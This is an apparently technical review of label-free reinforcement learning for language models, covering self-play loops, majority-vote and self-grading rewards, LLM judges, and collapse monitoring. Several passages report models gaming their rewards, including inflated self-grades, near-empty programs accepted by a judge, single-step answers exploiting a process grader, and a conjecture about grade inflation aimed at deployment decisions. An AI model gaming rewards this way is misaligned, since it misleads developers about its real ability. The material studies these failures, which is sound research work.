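In self-play, a proposer writes problems, a solver answers them, and reinforcement learning trains both. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two separate models, a Challenger and a Solver, from the same base model. The Solver learns from majority votes. According to He and colleagues, the Challenger gets the highest reward for problems on which the Solver's confidence is near 50%, and is penalized for repeating itself.

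Problems of this kind teach the Solver a lot, because its rollouts disagree and so receive different rewards. But an answer that wins half the votes is usually less reliable than one that wins nearly all, so the Challenger's reward steers training towards problems with doubtful pseudo-labels. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to write harder problems to keep the vote split, which could make the pseudo-labels less accurate.

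Pseudo-labels do not always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), they became more accurate over three rounds even as the selected problems got harder. That method chose problems from an existing pool and started with some labelled data, so it had more outside help than R-Zero. *MM-Zero* (2026) is closer to full self-play, since its models learn to reason about images without any external data. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's visual mathematics score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over three rounds, and average accuracy was still improving after five rounds, though that is too few to rule out a later decline.

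Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a Python interpreter to check a model's answers to programming tasks it sets itself. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls this "grounded" self-play and describes R-Zero, where the model supplies its own answers, as "ungrounded". The paper also proposes a compromise in which the Challenger sees a few human-written examples and a filter keeps tasks of medium difficulty.

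### Seven versions of one loop

Most attempts to stabilise self-play change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of which problems enter training matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, with one model playing both roles under different prompts. Each step of their loop works as follows:

1. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and states what it expects the program to print.
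2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. A filter decides whether the task enters the pool that supplies the training batches.
4. The solver predicts the output of programs from the pool, with 16 rollouts each.
5. GRPO updates the model on the rewards for both roles.

The solver's gold reward is 1 if its prediction matches the interpreter's output. Its internal reward is the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same prediction. The proposer's reward is

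$$R_P = 1 - \hat{\alpha}$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the share of eight fresh solver answers that match a reference output. In the gold version the interpreter supplies the reference, and in the internal version the proposer's own stated output does.

A proposer can exploit both versions. Under the internal version, it can write a program that prints $2+2$, claim that it prints 5, and earn the full reward when every solver answer is 4. Under the gold version, it can write a program that prints a random number, which no solver can predict reliably. The filter runs every program twice and admits only those that finish and print the same output both times, so it blocks the random program. It admits the program with the false claim, but the claim does little harm to a solver that never sees it. Without the filter, every response that the software can parse enters the pool.

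The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations. Accuracy started at about 0.14 for predicting Python output and about 0.53 for a control language, whose results are in the last column.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gold | Internal | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Internal | Internal | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
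| Gold | Gold | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Internal | Gold | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Gold | Internal | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Internal | Internal | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the Python experiments with internal rewards for both roles, accuracy reached 0.67 with the filter but only 0.007 without it. In the unfiltered runs with an internal solver reward, the gap between reward and accuracy grew to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the rollouts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Accuracy also collapsed on two tasks outside the training objective, predicting a program's input and writing code.

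Without the filter, even a gold reward for the solver failed in Python. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, decimal formatting, side effects or similar details. For instance, a Python set of words can print in a different order on each run, so a solver that reasons perfectly may receive a 0, which turns the gold reward into noise.

The control language removes this problem. It has 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two integer variables, and every valid expression gives a single integer. Pu and colleagues designed it so that the model would not have seen it in pre-training. Without the filter, solvers with a gold reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while solvers with an internal reward fell well below it. The agreement reward therefore causes collapse even when every question has a definite answer. The researchers acknowledge that a gold reward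 prevented collapse in this language, where programs can't be ambiguous, which limits the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter.

The control runs are better evidence of collapse than of learning. Each final score comes from 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The filtered runs finished only seven to ten points above the start. The paper counts a score of 0.60 as learning and 0.58 as staying at the baseline, a difference of three expressions.

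### What the filter contributes

Pu and colleagues stress that the filter keeps training stable even with a reward that has no access to the truth. The reward does lack that access, but an interpreter has to run every program, so a training loop with this filter has an outside checker and is not fully unsupervised in the sense used here.

The filter supplies much less information than an answer key, since it compares two outputs with each other and never passes them to the solver. If the plus and minus signs in Python swapped meanings, nearly all the same programs would still run and repeat their output, so the filter would admit almost the same tasks. The agreement reward would not change either. Training would produce much the same model, but many of its predictions would be wrong. The filter therefore supervises the choice of questions, and knowledge of the answers has to come from pre-training.

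Even this limited supervision is hard to reproduce outside programming. An interpreter can't run a word problem twice to check that it has a single answer, and asking the model to check would mean it was again judging its own problems.

It is also unclear how much the filtered model learned. Some of the rise from 0.14 to 0.67 may reflect better formatting, since base models often lose marks for presentation, and none of the seven runs tested this with a reward for format alone. Replacing both internal rewards with gold ones added only four points, which fits the idea that training mostly brought out what the model already knew about Python.

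### A proposer with access to the truth

In the unfiltered Python runs, where the solver learned from agreement, accuracy collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer had a gold reward, based on checking its programs against the interpreter, than when it had an internal one. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox", as one might expect the interpreter check to protect the solver. They suggest that the gold reward leads to cleaner programs, on which the solver's rollouts can agree more easily.

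This explanation fits poorly with the paper's other results. The paper argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. And if clean programs led to collapse fastest, a filter that admits only repeatable programs should have made matters worse. Another possibility is that the gold version of the proposer's reward favours unpredictable programs, and so fills an unfiltered pool with them sooner.

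The finding rests on two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the control language, the solver paired with the gold-reward proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 versus 0.18. The runs are therefore weak evidence that giving the proposer access to correct outputs generally speeds up collapse. They do show that this access is no substitute for giving the solver the same access or filtering the tasks.

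### When the filter leaks

In practice, a filter will let some bad problems through. To find out how many a model can tolerate, Pu and colleagues admitted each failed program with probability $\varepsilon$, the leak rate, and used internal rewards for both roles. The share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail the test. If half of them fail, a leak rate of 0.05 makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad, and a rate of 0.40 makes about 29% bad.

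The training reward diverged from accuracy on training tasks well before accuracy on held-out programs collapsed. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the agreement reward and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a rate of 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at 0.40. A mixed score that included easier and less closely related tasks did not show this collapse. At a rate of 0.40, it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

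The researchers compare their result with a theory of noisy checkers. Let $J$ be the rate at which a checker accepts valid items minus the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. For a fixed set of problems, the theory predicts that learning reverses only when $J$ falls below zero. Here $J = 1 - \varepsilon$, so collapse occurred at $J = 0.6$, above that threshold. Pu and colleagues attribute this to feedback, in which bad tasks change the proposer so that it writes more of them. But the comparison is loose, because the theory concerns errors in the reward for an answer, while the leak affects which questions enter training. The solver's reward in these runs came from agreement alone.

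In one further run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. Accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a strict filter. Yet the same leak rate had done almost no harm when applied from the first step. A later leak is unlikely to be so much worse, so the results probably vary a good deal from run to run, and the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

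A strict filter also didn't make improvement last. In the run with gold rewards throughout, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped rising. With internal rewards and no leak, the loop remained stable, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool, so the loop had nearly run out of new problems.

### Models that grade their own work

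A model that grades its own work can raise its reward more directly. In the wireheading experiments by Africa and Ting, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades set the reward, the models inflated them substantially without a matching gain in accuracy. The inflation was worst on ambiguous tasks such as summarisation, where a high grade is hard to refute.

When the grades no longer affected the reward, inflation shrank but did not disappear, so the reward is a likely cause of most of it. Africa and Ting conjecture that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, though their experiments did not show this.

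He and colleagues obtained a much better result with Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is $4 \times 6 + 25$. A solution takes some search to find but only a few mechanical steps to check. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. They had the model write an expression, then prompted it again to judge the expression true or false. Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 held-out puzzles than with sequence log-probability as the reward.

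This counts as training without correct answers only if the true scoring function did not help set the self-verification reward. He and colleagues mention using such a function "for reward score computation" and then list all three rewards in the comparison, which could mean that it did. Two other details make that unlikely. They describe the model's own verdict as the reward used in training. They also report that reward accuracy, the rate at which the training reward matched the true one, dropped at around step 200, but it would have stayed perfect if the true scoring function had set the reward. The function most likely supplied the rewards for the comparison run with gold rewards, and only measured the results of self-verification.

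He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards do not degrade as the model improves. This is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but in self-verification the check is itself a language model's output. The temporary drop in reward accuracy suggests that the policy found expressions that the check wrongly accepted.

Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, but this alone is weak evidence that the check worked. If 60% of the expressions were correct and the model judged all expressions true, reward accuracy would be 0.6 even though the check did not separate correct expressions from incorrect ones. The continued rise in true accuracy is stronger evidence, because a check that accepted everything would give all rollouts the same reward, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

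Success also depended on the wording of the check. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. That prompt forbade the model to look for its own solution and had it first reject anything missing, empty or not arithmetic. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with either prompt, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. These results and the inflated grades for summaries suggest that self-grading is safest when every step of the check is mechanical and the model follows instructions reliably. But the two sets of experiments used different models and methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the task.

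### Labels that agree without being right

Another approach is to train a separate grader without correct answers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and usually learns from people's judgements about where solutions first go wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) replaced those judgements with probabilities from a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

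They place a plus sign after each step that comes before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. If the proposed error is at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+} + \log p_j^{-}$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to a plus or a minus after step $t$. If the labelling contains no error, the last term drops out. The researchers put several solutions into one prompt and score them together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train the grader to propose labels with high scores.

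Giving every solution the same label, regardless of where the errors were, was a trivial way to make the joint score large. A language model whose context contains ten solutions labeled with the first error at step 2 tends to predict the same label for the eleventh. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an accurate label on its own merits, but 0.95 to a label that continues a pattern. The accurate label then contributes $\log 0.7 \approx -0.36$ to the score and the repeated one $\log 0.95 \approx -0.05$, so uniform labels score higher.

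A rule of logical consistency can exclude some of these labellings. Two solutions to one problem with different final answers can't both be correct, so labelling every solution correct would break the rule. The rule still allows every solution to be labelled wrong, because both answers might be wrong, and it allows other mistaken labels that don't contradict each other.

Gadetsky and colleagues instead corrected the score for the effect of repeated labels and added a bonus for varied grader predictions. With the smallest bonus they tried, the predictions lost nearly all their variety by step 400 while the joint score reached its highest level. They chose a larger bonus by watching the training curves for collapse.

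With these safeguards, the grader became better at judging solutions. On four sets of mathematics solutions with known errors, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, ranged from 39.8 to 58.3. The base model scored 26.6 to 49.8 when it judged each solution separately.

Gadetsky and colleagues then used the finished grader as a fixed reward for other models. Two Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without visible reward hacking. The smaller one averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% when it trained on gold rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B began to hack the reward after about 100 iterations by writing a single sensible step and stopping. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it only split the equation into $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$. Its reported scores come from checkpoints saved before the hacking began.

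The grader rewards correct steps without rewarding completion, and the training method uses roughly the lowest step score in a response. A response that stops early therefore has fewer chances to receive a low score. If each step has a 90% chance of scoring 0.98 and a 10% chance of scoring 0.5, the lowest score averages 0.93 for a one-step response and 0.67 for a ten-step solution.

Human labels did not prevent this. A grader with the same architecture, trained on human labels from the same dataset, led Qwen2.5-7B to produce empty or nonsensical responses after only about 30 iterations. When the researchers trained a grader by the supervised method on labels from the unsupervised one, the empty responses disappeared, but the policy put a full solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to determine how a policy exploits the grader.

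### Near-empty programs that satisfy a judge

A strong language model that simply answers yes or no can be exploited in a similar way. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Qwen3-8B whether Python solutions by much smaller models were correct. The judge read the programs without running them. The reward was

$$r = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

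and scores below 0.35 counted as zero. The judge is larger than the policy and separate from it, so this is not self-grading, but the reward needs no correct answers.

Before training, the judge looked reliable. Given one right and one wrong solution from a small model, it scored the right one higher on 88% of questions from GSM8K and 93% from SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. But when trained without access to the correct answers, some policies learned to submit almost nothing. For a question asking the price of a 76-dollar pack of DVDs after a 25-dollar discount, one policy added no code to the function it had to complete, and this submission scored much higher than a reasonable program with a mistake in it. Other responses returned only a number, without any working.

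The threshold may make the problem worse. If the judge gives Yes half as much probability as No for a flawed program, the program scores 0.33, which the threshold reduces to zero. An empty function that leaves the judge undecided still earns 0.5. The earlier test was unlikely to reveal this because it used attempts from before reinforcement learning, when empty functions were presumably rare.

Collapse was sudden but did not happen in every run. On SVAMP, CodeGen-350M collapsed with the judge's reward alone, while Galactica-125M reached 44.5%, above the 40.1% it achieved with gold rewards on a smaller labelled set. Both models collapsed when the reward came only from a separate model trained to rank GSM8K solutions. With a stronger judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 9.2% to 15.5% on AIME 2024 competition problems without using any correct answers in the reward.

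Shen and colleagues also tried to close the loophole directly by telling the small model to give its full reasoning and setting the judge's reward to zero for programs of fewer than four lines. They needed these patches even in a run that also used gold rewards on labelled problems, because the policy sometimes kept exploiting the judge on the unlabelled ones. In some runs, the patches led to every response earning zero, so the policy had nothing to learn from and collapsed. They also lowered accuracy in runs without any hacking.

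## Detecting failure with few or no correct answers

Developers who train on unlabelled problems have to judge a run from the model's responses and probabilities. From these they can tell if the answers no longer depend on the question, the text has become repetitive, or the model has moved far from its starting point. But they cannot tell whether a confident answer is correct, because the responses and probabilities would be the same under a different answer key. Of the four constructed cases, label-free monitoring could identify only the model that gave the same answer to every question.

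### The vote reward and the majority share

The majority share is the fraction of rollouts that give the most frequent answer to a problem. When every rollout takes part in the vote, the average share equals the average majority-vote reward, so tracking it requires no extra computation. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with gold rewards, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after the share had reached its ceiling.

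A high share shows that the rollouts now agree, which may be harmless. When He and colleagues trained on 32 randomly chosen problems, the share approached 100% while training accuracy stayed high.

The majority's vote share is more informative for comparing problems. For a trained Qwen3-4B-Base model, *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance of a correct majority fell almost linearly as the majority's vote count fell. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that wrong majorities become much more common on harder benchmarks, so the same share may not indicate the same reliability on every benchmark. Once the vote is unanimous on nearly every problem, the share no longer helps to compare them.

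A sudden jump in the vote reward is a more specific sign of trouble. But in the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the jump came with the collapse, so it gave no early warning, and a gradual decline may involve no jump. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that its agents' behaviour changed about 15 steps before their reward collapsed. It suggests an alarm when the number of turns per episode exceeds about 1.5 times its baseline. Waiting for the reward to fall is even less useful in label-free training, where the reward usually rises during the failure.

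### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence from the starting model can expose a drastic change, such as a switch from reasoning to random text. It is much less sensitive to a model that reasons soundly and then boxes 0. In the earlier example, always boxing 0 added 13.8 to the divergence of a whole response, which is only about 0.014 per token for a 1,000-token response.

Published values can be hard to compare for the same reason. He et al. define KL divergence over whole responses and report 0.057 after training on 32 problems. By then, nearly all of the model's responses to each problem gave the same answer. If 0.057 were the divergence over whole responses, those answers would have to have appeared in about 94% of rollouts before training, which is implausible for a small model on difficult problems. The figure is probably an average per token. An alarm threshold copied from one training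 program to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Token entropy falls as a model becomes more certain, whether it is right or wrong. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes entropy shrinking while validation measures remain stable or improve, so a fall in entropy can be a useful early warning of collapse. But successful training with gold rewards also lowers entropy, so an alarm based on entropy alone would often be false.

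Whether low starting entropy is a warning sign depends on the reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) treats entropy below 0.18 nats per token before training with gold rewards as a warning sign, and a fall of more than half by step 150 as a sign of collapse. Its thresholds come only from Qwen models. In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, however, the models with higher starting entropy collapsed sooner.

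### Length, repetition and unreadable answers

Response length can reveal extreme brevity or padding, but shorter responses can also be better. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B only for keeping its responses short. Its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, compared with 62.6% when trained with gold rewards. They suspect that the model benefited from finishing within the limit of about 4,000 tokens. A falling average length is therefore easier to interpret alongside the share of responses that hit the limit.

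Repetition is simple to measure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which studies a different task, counts every overlapping run of four tokens in a response. If there are $M$ runs and $U$ of them are distinct, the repetition fraction is $1 - U/M$. The paper flags a response when $M$ is at least 8 and the fraction is at least 0.5. A ten-token phrase written 20 times has 197 runs, of which 10 are distinct, so it scores 0.95. This measure would miss a short wrong answer and could flag a legitimate table of similar calculations.

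*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms meant to predict when a single response would fall into a repetitive loop. On a Mistral model, the alarms caught 99% of the failures, but mostly after the loop had begun. Late alarms could still help during training, where a developer needs to know whether loops are becoming more common from one training step to the next.

The share of responses without a readable final answer rises when the model produces text that never reaches a conclusion, but not when it produces random text followed by "the solution is 1". The share can also stay low while accuracy falls, as in the Qwen2.5-3B run from *No Free Lunch*, where formatting errors had almost vanished by step 20 and remained rare.

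### The same answer to unrelated questions

A more direct test for a shared default answer is to take the majority answer to each problem and count how many problems have the same one. If an answer is normally the majority on 3% of problems, it should be the majority on about two problems in a batch of 64. If the problems are independent, the chance that it is the majority on ten or more is below 1 in 10,000.

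The normal rate matters because some answers really are common, especially on yes-or-no questions. Running the starting model on the same problems provides a baseline. The test cannot detect error amplification when the wrong answers differ from problem to problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, found a failure that is even harder to detect. He trained a small Transformer on its own majority votes to decide whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch stopped the model from always giving one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers followed a pattern in the input that was unrelated to the task, so measuring whether they depended on the question would not have revealed the failure.

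### Predicting collapse from the initial model

Ding also offers an explanation for why larger training sets collapse more readily. Each problem's own parameters receive only a fraction $1/N$ of the training signal from $N$ problems, while a parameter that pushes all answers the same way receives the signal from every problem. With two possible answers and three rollouts per vote, the average update towards an answer of probability $p$ is

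$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

A small shared push grows while each problem's preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each one takes longer to pass that level, which gives the push more time to grow. Its total growth depends on

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F_0}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, $F_0$ is the update at the starting probability and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is its largest possible value. In simulations, collapse became likely at $\Lambda \approx 2.6$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the preferred answer starts at 62%, $F_0$ is about 0.058 and the formula predicts a threshold of about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536.

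For the small Transformer, Ding measured the equivalent quantities before training and used them in a simulation to predict collapse. The predictions ranked conditions well by their risk of collapse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they matched the usual outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. In one condition where the measured potential for growth was zero to three decimal places, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The coupling between problems can strengthen or weaken during training, which explains some prediction errors, but not those for this network.

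*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a few smaller training runs to predict when detectable reward hacking will become dominant in a coding run. In its experiments, the initial rate of hacking alone did not determine the onset, which varied even between repeated runs. Applying this approach to majority voting would still require a way to recognise hacking in the smaller runs, and recognising confident wrong answers requires some known correct answers.

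### Alarms during training

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) looks for rollouts that would all change the model in the same direction. Let $v_i$ be the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. For $G$ rollouts, the Mirrored Entanglement Index is

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

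The index equals 1 if the gradients are at right angles and $G$ if they are identical. The paper sets the alarm threshold at 1.013, based on the index's normal variation in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold before accuracy collapsed. But a group of identical correct solutions would also score $G$, so the index can't distinguish collapse from harmless agreement.

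Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested an early-warning rule on agents trained in simulated environments with an extra reward for predicting their next observation. In the household simulation, failed agents ended up predicting almost perfectly while hardly ever completing the task. In runs held out for testing, the rule detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 30% and the false-alarm rate as high as about 40%. The rule also may not carry over to models trained by voting, because their reward is different.

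### Model Collapse Step

He et al. compare models by when they collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when a model trains on its own majority votes. They propose it as an efficient way to choose a model for training with gold rewards, on the theory that models with better initial knowledge collapse later.

They compared the step at which each of seven models collapsed with that model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. They report a strong correlation, and found that the collapse step predicted the gain at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the gap between the three fastest collapses and the other four. Seven models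 are too few to show how well the collapse step ranks similar models.

The seven tests took 662 steps in total. He and colleagues estimate the cost from 32 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and 7,000 tokens per rollout:

$$662 \times 32 \times 8 \times 7{,}000 \approx 1.19 \text{ billion tokens}$$

One pass through 17,000 problems with gold rewards would take about 6.66 billion tokens for all seven models, 5.6 times as many as testing them for collapse. Both token counts assume that every response has the maximum length. The test saves least on the models that look most promising, because they take longest to collapse. A full pass takes about 531 steps at this batch size, so the model that collapsed at step 14 needed less than 3% of those steps, while the one that lasted 195 steps needed 37%.

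Reward accuracy requires correct answers, because it compares each vote reward with the gold reward. He and colleagues list it as requiring none, but that is true only of the training reward. The vote reward cannot replace reward accuracy, because it approached its maximum both in collapsed runs and in the harmless run on 32 problems.

A small answer key would be enough to approximate Model Collapse Step. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the majority answer is right on fewer than 1% of problems. If the majority answer is wrong on all of 300 randomly chosen problems, a developer can be about 95% confident that it is right on fewer than 1% of problems overall. By then, accuracy has usually been falling for some time, so Model Collapse Step is more useful for comparing models than for deciding when to stop a run.

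### Model families and training stages

He and colleagues found that fine-tuning delayed or prevented failure in two comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned relatives, but their wider study of 11 models shows no simple rule. Among the Qwen models, vote rewards stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the mathematics variant and DeepSeek's distilled model, while the ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions saturated at 1.0 by step 180. All the Llama models eventually hacked the reward, but the instruction-tuned version was the last to do so, after the base, mathematics and supervised fine-tuned versions, in that order.

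Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models fit noisy pseudo-labels more readily. By contrast, Zuo et al. expected larger models to benefit more because their votes are more accurate, although a model can gain more at first and still collapse sooner.

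Zhang and colleagues found large differences between models with confidence and length rewards too. The table compares overall accuracy on their six benchmarks, in per cent, before training and after training with gold rewards or the length penalty:

| Model | Before | Gold rewards | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
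| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | 26.4 | collapsed |

The models that gained most from gold rewards also gained most without them, which fits the idea behind Model Collapse Step. But the larger Qwen model started with a lower score than the smaller one, probably because the length limit cut off many of its responses, so some of its improvement may come from writing shorter responses. The researchers used validation accuracy to choose the best checkpoint of each label-free run. They report that all of these runs eventually collapsed if training continued.

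### The manifold diagnostic

To explain why some runs improve and others fail from the start, Zhang and colleagues track how uncertain the model is about different kinds of tokens. Every five steps, they generate responses to validation problems and record the entropy of each token. For each pair of prompt and token, such as "maybe" in responses to one problem, they follow the entropy over time, then sort the resulting curves into three clusters. The low-entropy cluster contains mostly digits, operators and formatting, the middle one words such as "let" and "so", and the high-entropy one words such as "perhaps" and "maybe".

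The researchers plot the points from a run in three dimensions, using the average entropies of the three clusters as coordinates. They then calculate the volume of the points' convex hull, the smallest convex solid that contains them all. In successful runs, the points occupy a compact region, which they call "manifold envelopment".

Failed runs could have a very small or a very large volume. Qwen3-8B had a volume of 0.006 when the reward was the sum of squared token probabilities, which encourages long, confident responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a volume of 8.125 when trained to minimise total entropy. An alarm would therefore need a lower and an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues propose neither, and report no rates of false alarms or missed failures.

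The published comparison also relies on correct answers, because the researchers cut each successful run at its peak validation accuracy and each failed run when accuracy reached zero. This removes the later collapse of the successful runs, so the comparison cannot show whether the volume could have been used to detect it early. The volume of a growing set of points also can never shrink, which makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. A live monitor would have to recalculate the volume over a recent window of fixed length.

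### The cost of a small labelled audit

Grading a few hundred answers can detect a fall in accuracy regardless of how the model is failing. If accuracy starts at $p_0$ and falls to $p_1$, the number of questions needed to detect the change is approximately

$$n = \frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% then takes about 190 questions, with one response to each. The number depends strongly on the size of the fall:

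| Fall in accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | about 760 |
| 60% to 50% | about 190 |
| 60% to 40% | about 50 |

These figures apply if the starting accuracy is already known. If a developer has to estimate it from a separate set of questions, detecting the ten-point fall takes about 390 questions in each set. Asking the same questions before and after takes fewer. If 15% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 155 questions are enough.

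With 64 problems per step and eight rollouts each, training generates 512 responses per step, so an audit of 190 responses every 20 steps adds less than 2% to the computation. Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. Over 20 audits at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but raises the number of questions per audit to about 360.

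Auditing some training problems alongside unseen ones can reveal errors that unseen questions alone would miss, and may give earlier warning. An audit of only unseen questions would have missed the errors in the run on 32 problems with wrong majorities. In the self-play runs by Pu and colleagues, the gap between reward and accuracy on training tasks widened before held-out accuracy collapsed. If nobody can check the answers to the training problems, the audit has to use easier or older questions, and a model could stay accurate on those while becoming less accurate on the rest.

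## Limiting how far the failure can go

An audit can reveal damage, but it doesn't limit how much damage the next updates can do. Keeping the policy close to its starting point can limit it, with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees are sound, but the KL penalties in published runs are far too weak for them to matter. Changing the votes, the problems or the length of training can also limit the damage, and the evidence for these methods is experimental.

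### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Let $K$ be the KL divergence of whole responses from a fixed reference model, measured in nats and averaged over prompts. Accuracy is the average of a score that is either 0 or 1, so a policy's accuracy can't differ from the reference model's by more than the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance:

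$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}(\pi) - \mathrm{Acc}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

If $K$ is 0.02 nats, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is nearly exact for accuracies near 50%, since a fall from 60% to 50% requires a $K$ of at least 0.0204 nats. The bound holds for any reward, so it covers both hacked rewards and amplified errors.

The bound limits improvement as much as it limits failure. EMPO raised a model's average accuracy from 30.7% to 48.1%. Any policy with that gain must be at least 0.066 nats from the starting model on those questions, so a limit of 0.02 nats would have ruled the gain out.

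A small divergence can reduce a model's accuracy to zero. If a model that is right 60% of the time stops producing correct responses, and its incorrect responses keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ nats, or less than 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token response. The guarantee also covers only the questions on which $K$ is known to be small, so a low divergence on the training problems does not protect accuracy on others.

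### What a KL penalty guarantees

Most training programs penalize $K$ rather than limit it. With fixed votes and a fixed reference, the best policy has $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's odds of giving the majority answer. Capping the increase in odds at tenfold requires $\beta \approx 0.43$, which still lets the majority answer's probability rise from 40% to 87%. In the example with the divisors of 360, this would happen to the wrong answer, 6, while the probability of the correct answer, 24, would fall from 35% to under 8%.

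Keeping the correct answer from falling more than five points would take a $\beta$ of about 2.9. But if 24 had been the majority answer at 40%, the same penalty would have kept it below 49%. The penalty works the same way whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so limiting the losses also limits the gains.

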